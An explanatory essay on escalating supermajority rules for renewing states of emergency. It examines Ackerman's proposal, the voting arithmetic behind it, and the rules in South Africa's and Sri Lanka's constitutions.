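# Escalating Supermajority Requirements for Renewing States of Emergency

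## What is an escalating majority rule for emergencies?

An escalating majority rule requires a larger majority of the legislature for later renewals of a state of emergency than for earlier ones. The first renewal might need just over half of the members, the next 60 per cent, and the one after that 70 per cent. If the government cannot gather the votes, the emergency lapses and ordinary law returns. The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman gave the idea its best-known form in 2004, under the name "supermajoritarian escalator", and South Africa's 1996 Constitution contains a two-step version. Both address the familiar problem of governments that take exceptional powers for a few weeks and still hold them years later.

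### States of emergency and derogation

A state of emergency is a formally declared period in which a government may use powers, or limit rights, beyond what ordinary law allows. Typical grounds are war, insurrection and natural disaster. Emergency clauses may let the government suspend some rights, concentrate decisions in the central executive and delay elections, according to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide for constitution drafters by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy.

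About 90 per cent of countries today have an emergency clause in their constitution, up from less than 60 per cent in 1850, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) found that 38 of 40 European constitutions mention emergencies, though 11 of those do so only in passing and set up no defined regime.

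A derogation is a temporary departure from a protected right that is lawful only because the state has declared an emergency. It goes further than the ordinary limits on rights, such as when police reroute a march for public safety. A committee of the International Law Association noted in its final report on human rights in emergencies (2025) that 123 of the 180 constitutions in one database permitted derogation in 2021. The main human rights treaties also permit it, on conditions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both require a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", oblige the state to notify the treaty's officials, and forbid derogation from certain rights, such as freedom from torture. States often skip the notification. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 107 states declared an emergency at home, but only 31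 notified an international body.

The treaties give much less guidance on who inside the state must agree to an emergency. Khakee (2009), in *Securing Democracy?*, a comparison of 28 European constitutions, points out that the treaties do not address the division of powers between government, parliament and courts. Each country's drafters must therefore choose the size of the majority needed for a renewal.

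### Who declares, who approves and who renews

The executive usually declares the emergency. In Bjørnskov and Voigt's data, 129 of the 159 constitutions with emergency clauses (81 per cent) gave that power to the head of state in 2017, up from 59 per cent in 1950. Another tenth gave it to the whole cabinet. Some other body, most often the legislature, had to approve the declaration under 56 per cent of emergency constitutions in 2017, compared with 44 per cent in 1950. The Constitutional Design Group's *State of Emergency* (2011), which also counts defunct constitutions, puts the share requiring approval a little lower, with 49 per cent either needing no approval or not specifying any.

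A renewal here is a legislative vote that keeps an emergency in force when it would otherwise lapse at the end of its current term. For this, the constitution must set a time limit and require the legislature's consent to any extension. Just under 19 per cent of constitutions did both in 1979, and 35.9 per cent did in 2017. Close to two-thirds of constitutions therefore still have no renewal vote to which an escalating majority could apply.

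These figures describe constitutional texts, but governments often act under ordinary statutes instead. Lex-Atlas' *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) covers responses to COVID-19 in 47 jurisdictions. Nineteen declared an emergency under a statute alone, five under the constitution alone, nine under both, and fourteen made no declaration. Most of the declarations expired automatically, after between 15 days (Portugal) and six months (Finland), so time limits are more common in practice than in constitutional texts.

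### Why renewals become routine

A time limit does not by itself end an emergency. Israel has been under a declared emergency since 1948. Syria's lasted from 1963 to 2011, Algeria's lasted 19 years, and Colombia was under one for almost all of 1945 to 1995, according to the International Law Association. Some of these governments were dictatorships, where a voting rule would probably have made little difference. Israel is more instructive because its parliament, the Knesset, can vote on the emergency every year and keeps extending it.

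Johnson's *Permanent Emergency*, a short student-written post for a law journal, traces such cases to an "exit problem". Drafters carefully specify who may declare an emergency and on what grounds, but allow it to be renewed indefinitely. In Israel, other legal measures came to depend on the state of emergency and would have lapsed with it, and the yearly renewal vote became a formality. France declared an emergency for 12 days after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and then renewed it for two years. Two countries are weak evidence for a general diagnosis, but Khakee's wider survey found a similar pattern. The great majority of the 28 constitutions had a rule on declaring an emergency, but almost half had none on prolonging or ending one.

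In a parliamentary system, the government normally has a majority in the chamber, since that is how it came to office. If a simple majority is enough to renew an emergency, the members who put the government in power can keep renewing it for as long as they stay loyal, and the tenth renewal is no harder to win than the first. An escalating rule makes later renewals harder by requiring larger majorities.

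### The voting rules and their arithmetic

An escalating majority rule raises the vote threshold for renewing a state of emergency as renewals accumulate. A flat supermajority rule keeps the same threshold above one half, such as two-thirds, at every renewal. A simple majority requires only more votes for than against. In the US House of Representatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super-Majority Votes in the House* (2008), this means half plus one of the members voting, provided a quorum (the minimum attendance for valid business) is present, and a tie loses. A majority of all members requires more than half of all seats in the chamber, regardless of attendance.

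Any threshold above one half gives a minority the power to block. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) defines the effect of supermajority rules in general this way. The blocking minority is the smallest number of legislators who can defeat a renewal by withholding their votes. If a chamber has N seats and a renewal needs T votes, the blocking minority is N − T + 1, because only T − 1 votes remain when that many members withhold theirs.

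A 400-seat chamber might set its thresholds at more than 50 per cent of all members, then at least 60, 70 and 80 per cent.

| Threshold (all members) | Votes needed | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 201 | 200 |
| 60% | 240 | 161 |
| 70% | 280 | 121 |
| 80% | 320 | 81 |

Suppose the governing coalition holds 230 of 400 seats and votes as a bloc. It wins a renewal at the first threshold with 29 votes to spare. It needs 10 opposition votes at 60 per cent and 50 at 70 per cent. At 80 per cent it needs 90 of the 170 opposition members, which is more than half of them.

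The escalating rule is more permissive than a flat two-thirds rule at first and stricter later. The flat rule would require 267 votes every time in the same chamber, so this coalition would have to find 37 opposition votes for its first renewal, when the danger may be most obvious and there is least time to negotiate. A coalition with 270 seats could renew indefinitely under the flat rule without any outside votes, but the escalating rule would stop it at the 70 per cent step unless it found 10 more votes.

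### Counting all members or counting votes cast

So far the percentages have been assumed to apply to the 400 seats, but they could apply to the votes cast instead, which makes a large difference. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, argues that the choice of what to count matters at least as much as the choice of fraction. In one of his examples, a body of 100 members divides 40 in favour and 20 against, with 40 absent or abstaining. The measure has exactly two-thirds of the votes cast, so it passes even under a two-thirds rule, but it falls short of the 51 votes needed for a bare majority of all members.

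The next table shows the votes needed in the 400-seat chamber when the rule counts only votes cast. The last column assumes that just enough members attend for a majority quorum and that all of them vote.

| Threshold (votes cast) | All 400 vote | 300 vote | 201 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 201 | 151 | 101 |
| 60% | 240 | 180 | 121 |
| 70% | 280 | 210 | 141 |
| 80% | 320 | 240 | 161 |

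With 300 members voting, the blocking minorities fall to 150, 121, 91 and 61. In a thinly attended chamber, a renewal could clear an "80 per cent" threshold with 161 votes (bottom right), 40 fewer than a bare majority of all members.

The two methods also treat abstention differently. When the rule counts all members, a legislator who stays away has the same effect as one who votes no, because the number of votes needed is fixed, whereas under a rule that counts only votes cast, absences reduce the number needed. At the 80 per cent step, 240 votes in favour would defeat 60 against but not 61, because 240 of 301 is just under 80 per cent. An opposition that boycotted the sitting in protest would therefore allow the government to win its renewal, unless the boycott also broke the quorum.

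Counting all members, rather than only those present, has a drawback that Vermeule calls strategic ambiguity. A member can help defeat a measure by staying away, and voters may never learn whether the member opposed it or was absent for an unrelated reason. Jeremy Bentham objected two centuries ago that absence let members betray their duty while keeping their reputations. Vermeule is more tolerant, because a legislator under pressure from a narrow interest group may do better when the group cannot tell where the legislator stands.

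Emergencies also complicate the choice between requiring a share of all members and a share of votes cast, because members may be absent. Illness, fighting or blocked roads can keep them away, and requiring a share of all members then makes a justified renewal harder to win. But the government may also have detained members, and if only votes cast count, each detained opponent makes the next renewal easier.

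Drafters can combine the two methods. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, can declare a state of defence only with two-thirds of the votes cast, which must include a majority of all members. In the chamber above, this rule would require 267 votes if everyone votes. If 300 vote, two-thirds is 200, but the rule would require 201 because that is a majority of all members.

### How often constitutions require a supermajority

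Nobody seems to have produced a worldwide count. The Comparative Constitutions Project, the database behind much of this research, codes who declares an emergency and who approves it, but the survey questions that the Constitutional Design Group reproduced do not cover how large the approving majority must be. The best evidence is European and somewhat dated. In Khakee's 2009 survey, four of the 28 constitutions required a supermajority of parliament to declare at least one kind of emergency: Germany, Greece, Hungary and Malta. (Some of the 28 texts have changed since, and Hungary has replaced its constitution.)

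These supermajorities applied to declaring an emergency. Greece required three-fifths of all members of parliament to impose a state of siege, but only an absolute majority to prolong it, 15 days at a time. This is the reverse of an escalating rule, because the threshold was highest at the start, when urgency was greatest, and lower for each extension. Hungary required two-thirds of all members for most of its emergency declarations and had no constitutional rule on prolonging them.

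A supermajority requirement makes the default outcome of a failed vote harder to change, so it matters what that default is. In Poland, the president declares a state of emergency at the government's request, and the lower house can annul the decision by an absolute majority of votes, so a tie leaves the emergency in place. Under a renewal rule, a tie would end it. Poland also limits a state of emergency to 90 days, which the house can extend only once, for up to 60 more. Khakee recommends larger-than-normal majorities for proclaiming, prolonging and terminating emergency rule. A high threshold restrains the government in the first two cases, but the recommendation, read literally, would also let a minority keep an emergency going by blocking its termination.

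An escalating rule makes it harder to prolong a state of emergency, but no harder to declare one. How steeply the required majority should rise depends on whether a country is more worried that renewal will be so easy that emergency powers outlast the danger that justified them, or so hard that a minority can end them while the danger remains.

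## How does Ackerman's version work, and why should the majority rise?

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed that the majority required to renew a state of emergency rise from just over half of the legislature to 80 per cent in about six months. He designed the scheme for democracies facing large terrorist attacks like those of 11 September 2001. He mainly had in mind the power of preventive detention, which would let the government hold suspects for 45 or 60 days on evidence too weak for an ordinary arrest.

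### The calendar

Under this proposal, the executive can declare an emergency only after an actual attack. Ackerman rejected the looser test of a "clear and present danger" because security services always report serious threats and keep the reports secret, so outsiders cannot check them. He also decided against a minimum death toll (some people had suggested a thousand) and left the legislature to judge whether the attack was large enough.

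The executive can then act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or for up to two weeks if it is not. After that, the emergency lapses unless a simple majority votes to continue it for two or three months. The next two-month extension requires 60 per cent, the one after it 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

Suppose an attack happens on 1 January while the legislature is sitting, and the first approval lasts two months. The last column below assumes a 100-member chamber in which everyone votes.

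| Vote needed by | Majority | Emergency then runs until | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote (executive declares on 1 January) | None | 8 January | None |
| 8 January | More than 50% | 8 March | 50 |
| 8 March | 60% | 8 May | 41 |
| 8 May | 70% | 8 July | 31 |
| 8 July | 80% | 8 September | 21 |
| 8 September, then every two months | 80% | Two months later | 21 |

A year-long emergency would need six votes, three of them requiring an 80 per cent majority. If the first approval lasted three months rather than two, every vote after it would be held a month later.

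Ackerman does not specify whether the percentages apply to all members or to votes cast. He writes that 21 per cent of "the legislature" could end the emergency, which suggests all members, but the votes in his examples always add up to 100, so they don't show which he means. Where there are two chambers, the minority needs to block the extension in only one. In one of his scenarios an extension fails in the US Senate by 75 to 25, so 21 senators could end a national emergency however the House of Representatives voted.

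Members would vote on all the emergency powers together. Ackerman wrote in *This Is Not a War*, a reply to critics later the same year, that the package might include curfews, border controls and restricted access to reservoirs as well as detention. One critic had pointed out that different powers might need different time limits. Ackerman accepted that some money would be wasted, for instance if Congress ended the emergency two months after officials had built checkpoints around the country's reservoirs. He still preferred a single vote, because voters can easily see who supported it, whereas a dozen separate votes would let members blur their responsibility. The disadvantage is that a member who wants to end the curfews but keep the border controls must accept or reject both.

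Without a further rule, a government that lost a renewal vote could try to declare a new emergency the next day and start again at a simple majority. Ackerman addresses this in a footnote: after an emergency lapses, the threshold for a new one falls on the same schedule by which it rose. If the vote of 8 July fails in the calendar above, a new emergency would need 80 per cent until 8 September, 70 per cent until 8 November and 60 per cent until 8 January, and only then a simple majority. This rule seems essential to the design, but it means that if terrorists struck again in August, the government would need 80 per cent at its first vote, when the threshold is supposed to be lowest. It would probably get the votes after a new massacre, but the minority would have its greatest power at the worst time. The footnote also leaves it unclear whether the executive would get another week of acting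 alone.

### Reassurance and the second strike

Most emergency clauses are written for a state fighting for its survival. Article 16 of the French constitution, for example, lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require and decide how long they last. Ackerman thinks this is the wrong model for terrorism. Al-Qaeda might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but it could not replace the government of the United States. He worries less about the state being too weak in the short run than about politicians turning a few weeks of panic into permanent restrictions.

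Ackerman still wants emergency powers, to serve what he calls the "reassurance function". A large attack makes citizens doubt that the state can protect them, so the government has to show quickly and visibly that it can. Taken alone, this sounds like a case for locking people up to make others feel better, as critics said. Ackerman replied that reassurance had always included effective steps to prevent a second strike. A competent group will prepare several attacks before it carries out the first, because security tightens afterwards. The agencies, caught by surprise, have lists of suspects but cannot yet tell who belongs to this plot. If they detain the people on the lists for a few weeks, they may catch some of the plotters along with many innocent people.

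Ackerman's evidence for the second strike is thin. He cites Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and planned to follow it by bombing eleven airliners. After September 2001, intelligence officials expected another attack that did not come, and Ackerman acknowledges that he cannot tell whether they had good reason to.

If the account is right, though, it probably gives the best reason for the majority to rise. The agencies need extraordinary powers most in the first weeks, before they have sorted their suspects. The public is also most frightened then, and as months pass without another attack, people can judge the risk more sensibly. The case for the powers therefore weakens with time, so it makes sense to require wider agreement for later renewals. A flat supermajority would be too strict at the start or too lax later. This reasoning would not support a rising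 threshold for a danger that grows, such as an epidemic that is worse in its fourth month than in its first.

### Testing the arguments for a rising majority

Some of Ackerman's other arguments support regular votes more than they support rising thresholds. The simplest is that a vote every two months makes politicians and the press ask again whether the emergency is necessary. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows why an emergency should lapse if no vote is held. The Act directs each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but by 2004 neither house had ever done so, and the emergencies continued anyway. Under Ackerman's rule they would have lapsed, so presidents would have had to demand the votes themselves.

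That is a strong argument for automatic lapse, but a simple majority rule with a two-month limit would have the same advantage. Automatic lapse alone is also not enough, as Israel's yearly renewals show. Ackerman expects repeated approval to weaken the sense that emergency powers are exceptional, so he raises the threshold to counteract this.

He also argues that the harm to detainees grows. Six months or a year in detention disrupts a life much more than a week does, so a longer emergency should need broader support. The premise is plausible, but it fits badly with the rest of his design. After 45 or 60 days, the government would have to produce hard evidence against a detainee or release him, and it could not arrest him again without new evidence that met the ordinary criminal standard. People detained at the outset would reach that limit at about the time of the first 60 per cent vote.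 Someone detained in month seven would therefore suffer roughly as much as someone detained in month one. The total number of detainees would still grow, and a curfew would burden people more the longer it lasted. But the argument would be much stronger in a country that put no limit on individual detention.

The prospect of an 80 per cent vote might change behaviour long before the vote. Ackerman thinks modern societies are too divided to sustain that level of agreement unless terrorists keep striking, so everyone would plan for the emergency to end. Prosecutors would have a reason to investigate early, because they would know that they must soon justify holding all the remaining detainees or release them, all at the same time. Judges, who tend to defer to the government just after an attack, would get a public signal to return to their usual standards. Ackerman predicts that the rule would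 end emergencies within six or eight months in all but the worst circumstances.

This prediction depends on enough legislators voting no. One reason to doubt that they would is that Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's investigative powers, by overwhelming margins after the 2001 attacks. Ackerman responds with a scorecard on 15 issues in the same Congress from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation. The table compares the number of House members who sided with the ACLU at least as often as shown with the number needed to block a renewal if all 435 members vote.

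| Level | Members siding with the ACLU on that share of issues | Blocking minority at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 176 | 175 |
| 70% | 150 | 131 |
| 80% | 115 | 88 |

At every step the civil libertarians outnumber the blocking minority, though only by one at 60 per cent. The two columns measure different things, so the match at each level is partly a coincidence. A vote to end an emergency probably carries more political risk than most votes on civil liberties, and if so, I would not put much weight on these figures. Ackerman concedes that Congress's past record is no guide to how it would vote under his rule.

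Minow (2006), in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*, doubts that legislators calm down with time. Her main example is the 2006 renewal of the PATRIOT Act, when Congress made all but two of the act's provisions permanent, more than four years after the attacks. This is fair evidence about the mood in Congress, but that renewal needed only an ordinary majority. The rising threshold is meant for cases in which most members still want the powers, and at its top step just over a fifth of one chamber could end them.

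Elections give the majority party another motive to prolong an emergency, because it can tell voters that patriots do not change leaders in a crisis. Ackerman argues that this message becomes less persuasive once the emergency depends on opposition votes. How much less depends on the election's timing and the number of seats the government holds. The government needs no opposition votes for the first two months, so the message would be just as persuasive in an election in week six. He suggests that parliamentary systems should stop governments from dissolving parliament during an emergency, as several constitutions already do. At the 60 per cent step, the 230-seat coalition in the earlier 400-seat example would need only 10 opposition votes. One small, friendly party could supply them, and the government could still campaign on the same message.

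The need for opposition votes might also make the emergency milder. A president who needs 60 per cent of the vote at the next renewal has a reason to avoid abuses before then. Ackerman hopes this would protect the ethnic or religious groups that fall under suspicion after an attack, because legislators who depend on those groups' support could vote against renewal. He expected the effect to be weak in the United States at the time and stronger in Europe, where Arab and Muslim minorities were larger. But a government that expects to lose its emergency powers soon might use them more aggressively while it has them.

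The last of these arguments concerns legislators who dislike the emergency but fear looking soft on terrorism. They can safely vote yes at the start, because the measure would pass without them, whether by 75 to 25 or 99 to 1. Months later they can point to those votes, praise the president for stabilising the situation and vote no. In Ackerman's example, the emergency then ends because renewal wins only 79 votes to 21, short of the 80 per cent required. This argument does need a rising threshold. Under a simple majority rule, the 21 would take the political risk of voting no without ending the emergency. Under a flat 80 per cent rule, the first approval would depend on their votes, so they could not vote yes without helping to impose the emergency.

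Their position is still uncomfortable. A member of a losing minority can oppose an emergency without much consequence, but these 21 would have ended it, and voters would know to blame them if terrorists struck the following week. Their earlier yes votes offer some protection, but whether that is enough depends on their political courage, which the voting rule cannot guarantee.

A numerical threshold is also simple for judges to enforce, whether it rises or stays flat. Ackerman does not want courts to reconsider the initial decision to declare an emergency except in egregious cases. But if only 75 percent of legislators voted to renew a popular president's emergency when the rule required 80 percent, and the president continued it anyway, a court would only have to check the vote count. Ackerman would also have judges begin hearing detainees' petitions as soon as the emergency legally ended,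 which would force officials to choose between obeying the president and obeying the constitution.

### Why the opposition should run the oversight committees

The rising threshold gives the executive a new reason to hide abuses. While a government needs only its own members' votes, it can respond to bad press by appealing to party loyalty. Once it needs the opposition's votes too, a news story about an innocent detainee could make it lose the renewal vote, and secrecy may be the easiest way to prolong the emergency. Ackerman admits that his rule makes this temptation worse.

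He would therefore give opposition parties the chair and a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the governing majority would choose the one it found least objectionable. The executive would have to give the committees complete and immediate access to its documents. Before each renewal vote, the committees would report to the rest of the legislature, in secret session if necessary. After the emergency ended, another opposition-led body would investigate how the government had used its powers and publish a report within a year.

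In a presidential system, Ackerman treats the party that does not hold the presidency as the opposition, even if it has a majority in Congress. The president commands the security services and so controls the sensitive information, and Ackerman does not want the president's own party to do the checking.

Ackerman expects the committees to keep some secrets, since an opposition that published everything would be accused of helping terrorists. Many secrets also matter only briefly. News of a police sweep may tell terrorists which district to avoid, but it is of little use a week later, when the investigators have moved on. He would forbid censorship during the emergency, partly because a silenced opposition would have a selfish reason to vote to end the emergency too soon. He would also ban official disinformation, which the executive could use to trick the minority into voting for renewal.

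Opposition members already chaired many committees in some parliaments. In 2003 the Social Democrats, who led the German government, held only 9 of the Bundestag's 21 committee chairs, and members of minority parties chaired at least ten committees in the British House of Commons. But Ackerman knew of no established democracy that had seriously tried to stop the executive from abusing its control of information in an emergency. The closest provision he found was in Ethiopia's constitution, which creates an inquiry board that must, within a month, publish the names of people arrested under the emergency.

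Minow thinks events after 2001 count against the idea. Journalists and officials who leaked information, rather than congressional committees, exposed the secret prisons abroad and the surveillance programme at home. When the surveillance became public, the Democrats resisted little, and the Republican senator Arlen Specter was at least as critical as they were. The Democrats did not have the powers that Ackerman's committees would have, so their performance is only partial evidence. Her doubt about whether the executive would hand over the documents is harder to answer, because Ackerman wants judges to stay out of most such disputes and concedes that the executive has most of the bargaining power. But the opposition would have one strong form of leverage, because its members could refuse to renew the emergency if they suspected that the government was withholding the worst facts.

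### Rome's six months and Poland's 150 days

A fixed end date would be simpler than a rising majority, and there are precedents. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator in a crisis. A consul could not appoint himself, so both had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew the term. About ninety dictators served over three centuries, and according to Ackerman none of them broke this rule.

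Ackerman admires the Roman system but objects to replacing the leader. Consuls served for only a year, whereas modern countries choose experienced professional politicians to lead them, and it would be odd to remove them just as a crisis begins. If a country is lucky enough to have a Churchill, he writes, it should not push him out. This leaves open whether a strict six-month limit could work if the leader stayed. It would probably be harder to enforce, because a prime minister who keeps the emergency powers gains from prolonging them, while a Roman consul had to give them to someone else.

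Poland limits a state of emergency to 150 days, including the single extension, and its leaders stay in office when the limit is reached. Ackerman credits the Poles, who had lived under a prolonged emergency in the 1980s, with taking the problem of ending one seriously. But he objects that the powers must stop at the limit even if the attacks have not. A government may then break the law, and he thinks constitutions should avoid such a gap between law and reality "at all costs". Under his calendar, day 150 falls within the term secured by the 70 per cent vote, and an overwhelming majority could continue the emergency for as long as that majority lasted.

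That flexibility means the emergency has no guaranteed end. A government with enough seats, or with enough frightened opponents, could keep winning renewals at 80 per cent, whereas no majority can use the Polish renewal procedure a second time. The choice between them depends on whether it seems more likely that a real danger will outlast the deadline or that a legislature will keep agreeing to renewals when it should not.

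### Occasional attacks, not constant ones

Ackerman limits his proposal to "episodic terrorism", in which large attacks are rare but recur. If they came only once or twice in a lifetime, he thinks courts could repair the damage over the following decades, just as American lawyers gradually turned against the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. If they came constantly, no legal structure would prevent a disaster for civil liberties. His example is the Palestinian uprising then under way. If it continued at the same intensity for years, he doubts that clever design could restrain the repression that might follow. Under constant attack, the voting rule would fail because each new attack would revive the fear that produced the first large majority.

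Minow goes further, arguing that if the threat of terrorism has no end, "emergency" is the wrong concept for it, and governments should pursue a broader idea of security that includes protecting rights. Ackerman agrees that the threat is permanent, but he builds his rule around the panic and confusion after a particular attack, which he expects to pass. They therefore disagree partly about whether the panic and confusion will pass, and the years after 2001 gave Minow some reason to doubt it.

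Ackerman also leaves open whether a rising majority suits wars, and he thinks constitutions should stop treating all emergencies alike. His model is Canada's Emergencies Act, which requires renewal every 30 days for threats to public order, such as terrorism, and every 120 days for war. He would add rising majorities to the rules for terrorism. For epidemics and natural disasters, he puts more weight on a fast, technocratic response, because officials are less likely to treat the victims as political enemies. Drafters who copied his percentages into a general emergency clause would go well beyond his argument.

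### What changed after 2004

Ackerman developed the proposal in a 2006 book, *Before the Next Attack*. According to the law professor David Cole's review in The New York Review of Books, the voting schedule stayed the same, with thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 per cent after two, four and six months. But the book required the government to have "reasonable suspicion" before detaining someone, which the 2004 essay had not. This is the modest standard that American police must meet to stop someone briefly in the street.

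Cole, whose earlier criticism had prompted the change, thought it made no practical difference. No judge could review the suspicion during the 45 days of detention, and a detainee's compensation of $500 a day did not depend on whether the suspicion had been reasonable. If he is right, the legislature's vote was still the main protection against baseless detention while it was happening, which strengthens the case for a demanding threshold.

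Ackerman repeated the schedule in articles for general readers. In The American Prospect in August 2006, he let the president act alone for "a week or two" and then required majorities in both houses of Congress, with the first approval lasting two months rather than two or three. A version for Britain in the New Statesman applied the same percentages to members of Parliament. Later essays focused more on having an emergency law ready than on its details. In the Huffington Post, Ackerman urged Congress to follow France and other countries that had prepared for "grave, but intermittent, crises". Literary Hub's *The President Has Too Much Power to Make War*, an essay from Donald Trump's presidency, again called for a statute before the next attack.

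None of these versions includes a reason for choosing steps of 60, 70 and 80 per cent rather than, say, 55, 60 and 67. Ackerman was willing from the start to lengthen the intervals, raise the threshold more slowly or lower its final level, and thought almost any rising majority better than existing law. In 2006 he wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details". He gives reasons for the majority to rise, but leaves each country's drafters to decide how high and how fast.

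## Which constitutions have required a rising majority?

At least four countries have put a rising majority in their constitutions: Trinidad and Tobago in 1976, Sri Lanka in 1978, South Africa in 1996 and Kenya in 2010. All four rules have only two steps, and none goes as high as Ackerman's 80 per cent. Sri Lanka repealed its rule in 1986. South Africa's is the best known. *States of Emergency* (Welikala 2016), a paper for Sri Lankan constitution drafters, presents the South African rule as a real example of Ackerman's idea.

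### South Africa's section 37

Section 37(2)(b) of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and every later one needs at least 60 per cent of them. Each extension can last up to three months, and the Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

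Both thresholds are shares of all members rather than of votes cast, so in the 400-seat Assembly they come to 201 and 240 votes. The second chamber of Parliament has no vote.

In South Africa, an emergency declared on 1 January would need 201 votes by 22 January, then 240 by 22 April, 22 July and 22 October to last the year. Parliament would vote four times, compared with six under Ackerman's calendar. The required majority also rises later than in Ackerman's scheme and stops at 60 per cent, so a government with that share of the seats can keep renewing the emergency as long as its members stay loyal.

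The declaration needs no vote. Section 37 requires only that it be made under an Act of Parliament, and a 1997 Act gives the president that power. In the text, the lower majority applies to the first extension, although Welikala says it applies to the initial declaration. The government therefore has three weeks before it must win a vote, compared with one or two weeks in Ackerman's scheme.

Other parts of section 37 protect the voting rule. Any competent court may decide whether a declaration or an extension is valid, which gives judges a larger role than Ackerman wanted. No emergency law or action may derogate from the section, so a government cannot use its emergency powers to suspend the vote. Amending the section requires two-thirds of the Assembly (267 votes) and six of the nine provinces in the second chamber, so a party with 240 seats can keep extending an emergency but cannot abolish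 the rule on its own.

The section has no provision for a government that lets an emergency lapse and declares a new one the next day, which is an obvious gap. Read literally, the section would allow the new emergency another 21 days without a vote, followed by a first extension at 201 votes. A court might well reject this, since it can ask whether the new declaration was necessary to restore peace and order. But the judges would have to work out the answer themselves, whereas Ackerman's footnote and Sri Lanka's old rule both deal with the problem directly.

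### How South Africa lowered its threshold

South Africa's drafters had recent experience of emergencies that the government could prolong at will. The Public Safety Act of 1953 allowed the apartheid government to proclaim an emergency for up to a year and then proclaim another. The government used the Act in 1960, after the Sharpeville massacre, and again in parts of the country in July 1985. In June 1986 it proclaimed a nationwide emergency, which it renewed with a new proclamation every June until 1990. The police detained tens of thousands of people without trial.

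Much of section 37 looks like a response to this. When the state detains someone without trial, it must publish the person's name and place of detention within five days, and a court must review the detention within ten. No emergency law may indemnify the state or its officials for unlawful acts.

The interim constitution, the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act, No. 200 of 1993*, which governed the transition from apartheid, had the same time limits of 21 days and three months. But it required two-thirds of all members, or 267 votes, for every extension. The 1996 drafters kept the time limits and lowered the threshold to 201 votes for the first extension and 240 for later ones. They also added the requirement for a public debate.

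South Africa therefore adopted a rising majority by loosening a stricter rule, which makes it a weaker precedent for Ackerman than it first appears. He wanted to make repeated renewals harder than they are under a simple majority. The 1996 rule does that, but it made every renewal easier than it had been under the previous rule.

The change helped the African National Congress (ANC), which had won 252 seats in 1994. The ANC would have needed 15 votes from other parties for any extension under the interim rule, but none at either step under the new one. This benefit doesn't show why the drafters made the change. They could reasonably have worried that 134 members, a third of the Assembly, could end an emergency after three weeks while the danger was still growing, though that worry explains the lower first threshold better than the lower second one.

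### When the ANC could renew alone

The table compares the ANC's seats after each election with the 240 votes needed for a second or later extension.

| Election | ANC seats | Compared with 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 252 | 12 to spare |
| 1999 | 266 | 26 to spare |
| 2004 | 279 | 39 to spare |
| 2009 | 264 | 24 to spare |
| 2014 | 249 | 9 to spare |
| 2019 | 230 | 10 short |
| 2024 | 159 | 81 short |

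From February 1997, when the 1996 constitution took effect, until the election of May 2019, the ANC could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without opposition votes. The increase from 201 required votes to 240 would have mattered only if ANC members had been absent or rebelled. After 2014, ten such members would have been enough to defeat a renewal.

Under the old two-thirds rule, the ANC would have been one vote short after the 1999 election and three short after 2009. Only its 2004 result would have let it renew a state of emergency alone. For most of two decades, the difference between 60 per cent and two-thirds determined whether the ANC needed opposition votes.

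In South Africa's 2019 election, the ANC fell ten seats short of the 60 percent majority that section 37 of the constitution requires for second and later extensions of a state of emergency. When the COVID-19 pandemic arrived the next year, the government used the Disaster Management Act instead of section 37, so the ANC did not need votes from other parties to extend its emergency powers.

Since 2024, the ANC has also been 42 seats short of the bare majority needed for a first extension. With the 87 seats of the Democratic Alliance, its largest partner in the coalition formed that year, it has 246, six more than later extensions require. The rule is now much harder to meet than it was in 1997, although its wording has not changed.

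### Sri Lanka's 90-day rule

Sri Lanka had a rising majority 18 years before South Africa did, and it required a larger majority at the second step. The rule came after the United Front coalition had governed under emergency powers from March 1971 to February 1977. *An Eager Embrace*, Udagama's history of emergency rule in the country, found no evidence that the legislature debated the emergency in that time. J.R. Jayewardene's new government cited the abuse of these powers when it changed the law in early 1978.

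Sri Lanka first added the rising-majority rule in 1978 to the *Public Security Ordinance* (1947), the statute that sets out the president's emergency powers. The constitution adopted later that year repeated the rule in Article 155 and tightened it.

The president could proclaim an emergency for a month at a time, but each proclamation lapsed after 14 days unless Parliament approved it by an ordinary resolution. The threshold rose once an emergency had been in force for 90 consecutive days, or for a total of 90 days within six calendar months. Under paragraph 8 of the article, any proclamation made in the next six months lapsed after ten days unless two-thirds of "the whole number of Members of Parliament (including those not present)" voted for it.

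Under paragraph 9, if the president revoked one of these later proclamations within its first ten days, or let it lapse, no new proclamation made in the following 90 days could take effect until two-thirds of all members had approved it. This prevented a president from avoiding the vote by issuing one ten-day proclamation after another. The version in the *Public Security Ordinance* had no such provision.

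Sri Lanka's rule counted days rather than extensions, which South Africa's counts. Counting days makes it harder to reset the threshold with a short pause, because the days before the pause still count toward the total. But a president who stopped at 89 days in every six months could still have used emergency powers almost half of the time with only a simple majority. That would have meant giving up the powers for three months at a stretch, which a government facing a real insurgency would probably not want to do.

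The rule was in force during the first three years of Sri Lanka's civil war. The government declared an emergency on 18 May 1983, two months before the anti-Tamil violence of that July, and the 90 days ran out in mid-August. After that, each monthly proclamation needed approval from two-thirds of all members to last beyond ten days. The emergency continued without a break, so the government must have won about three dozen of these votes.

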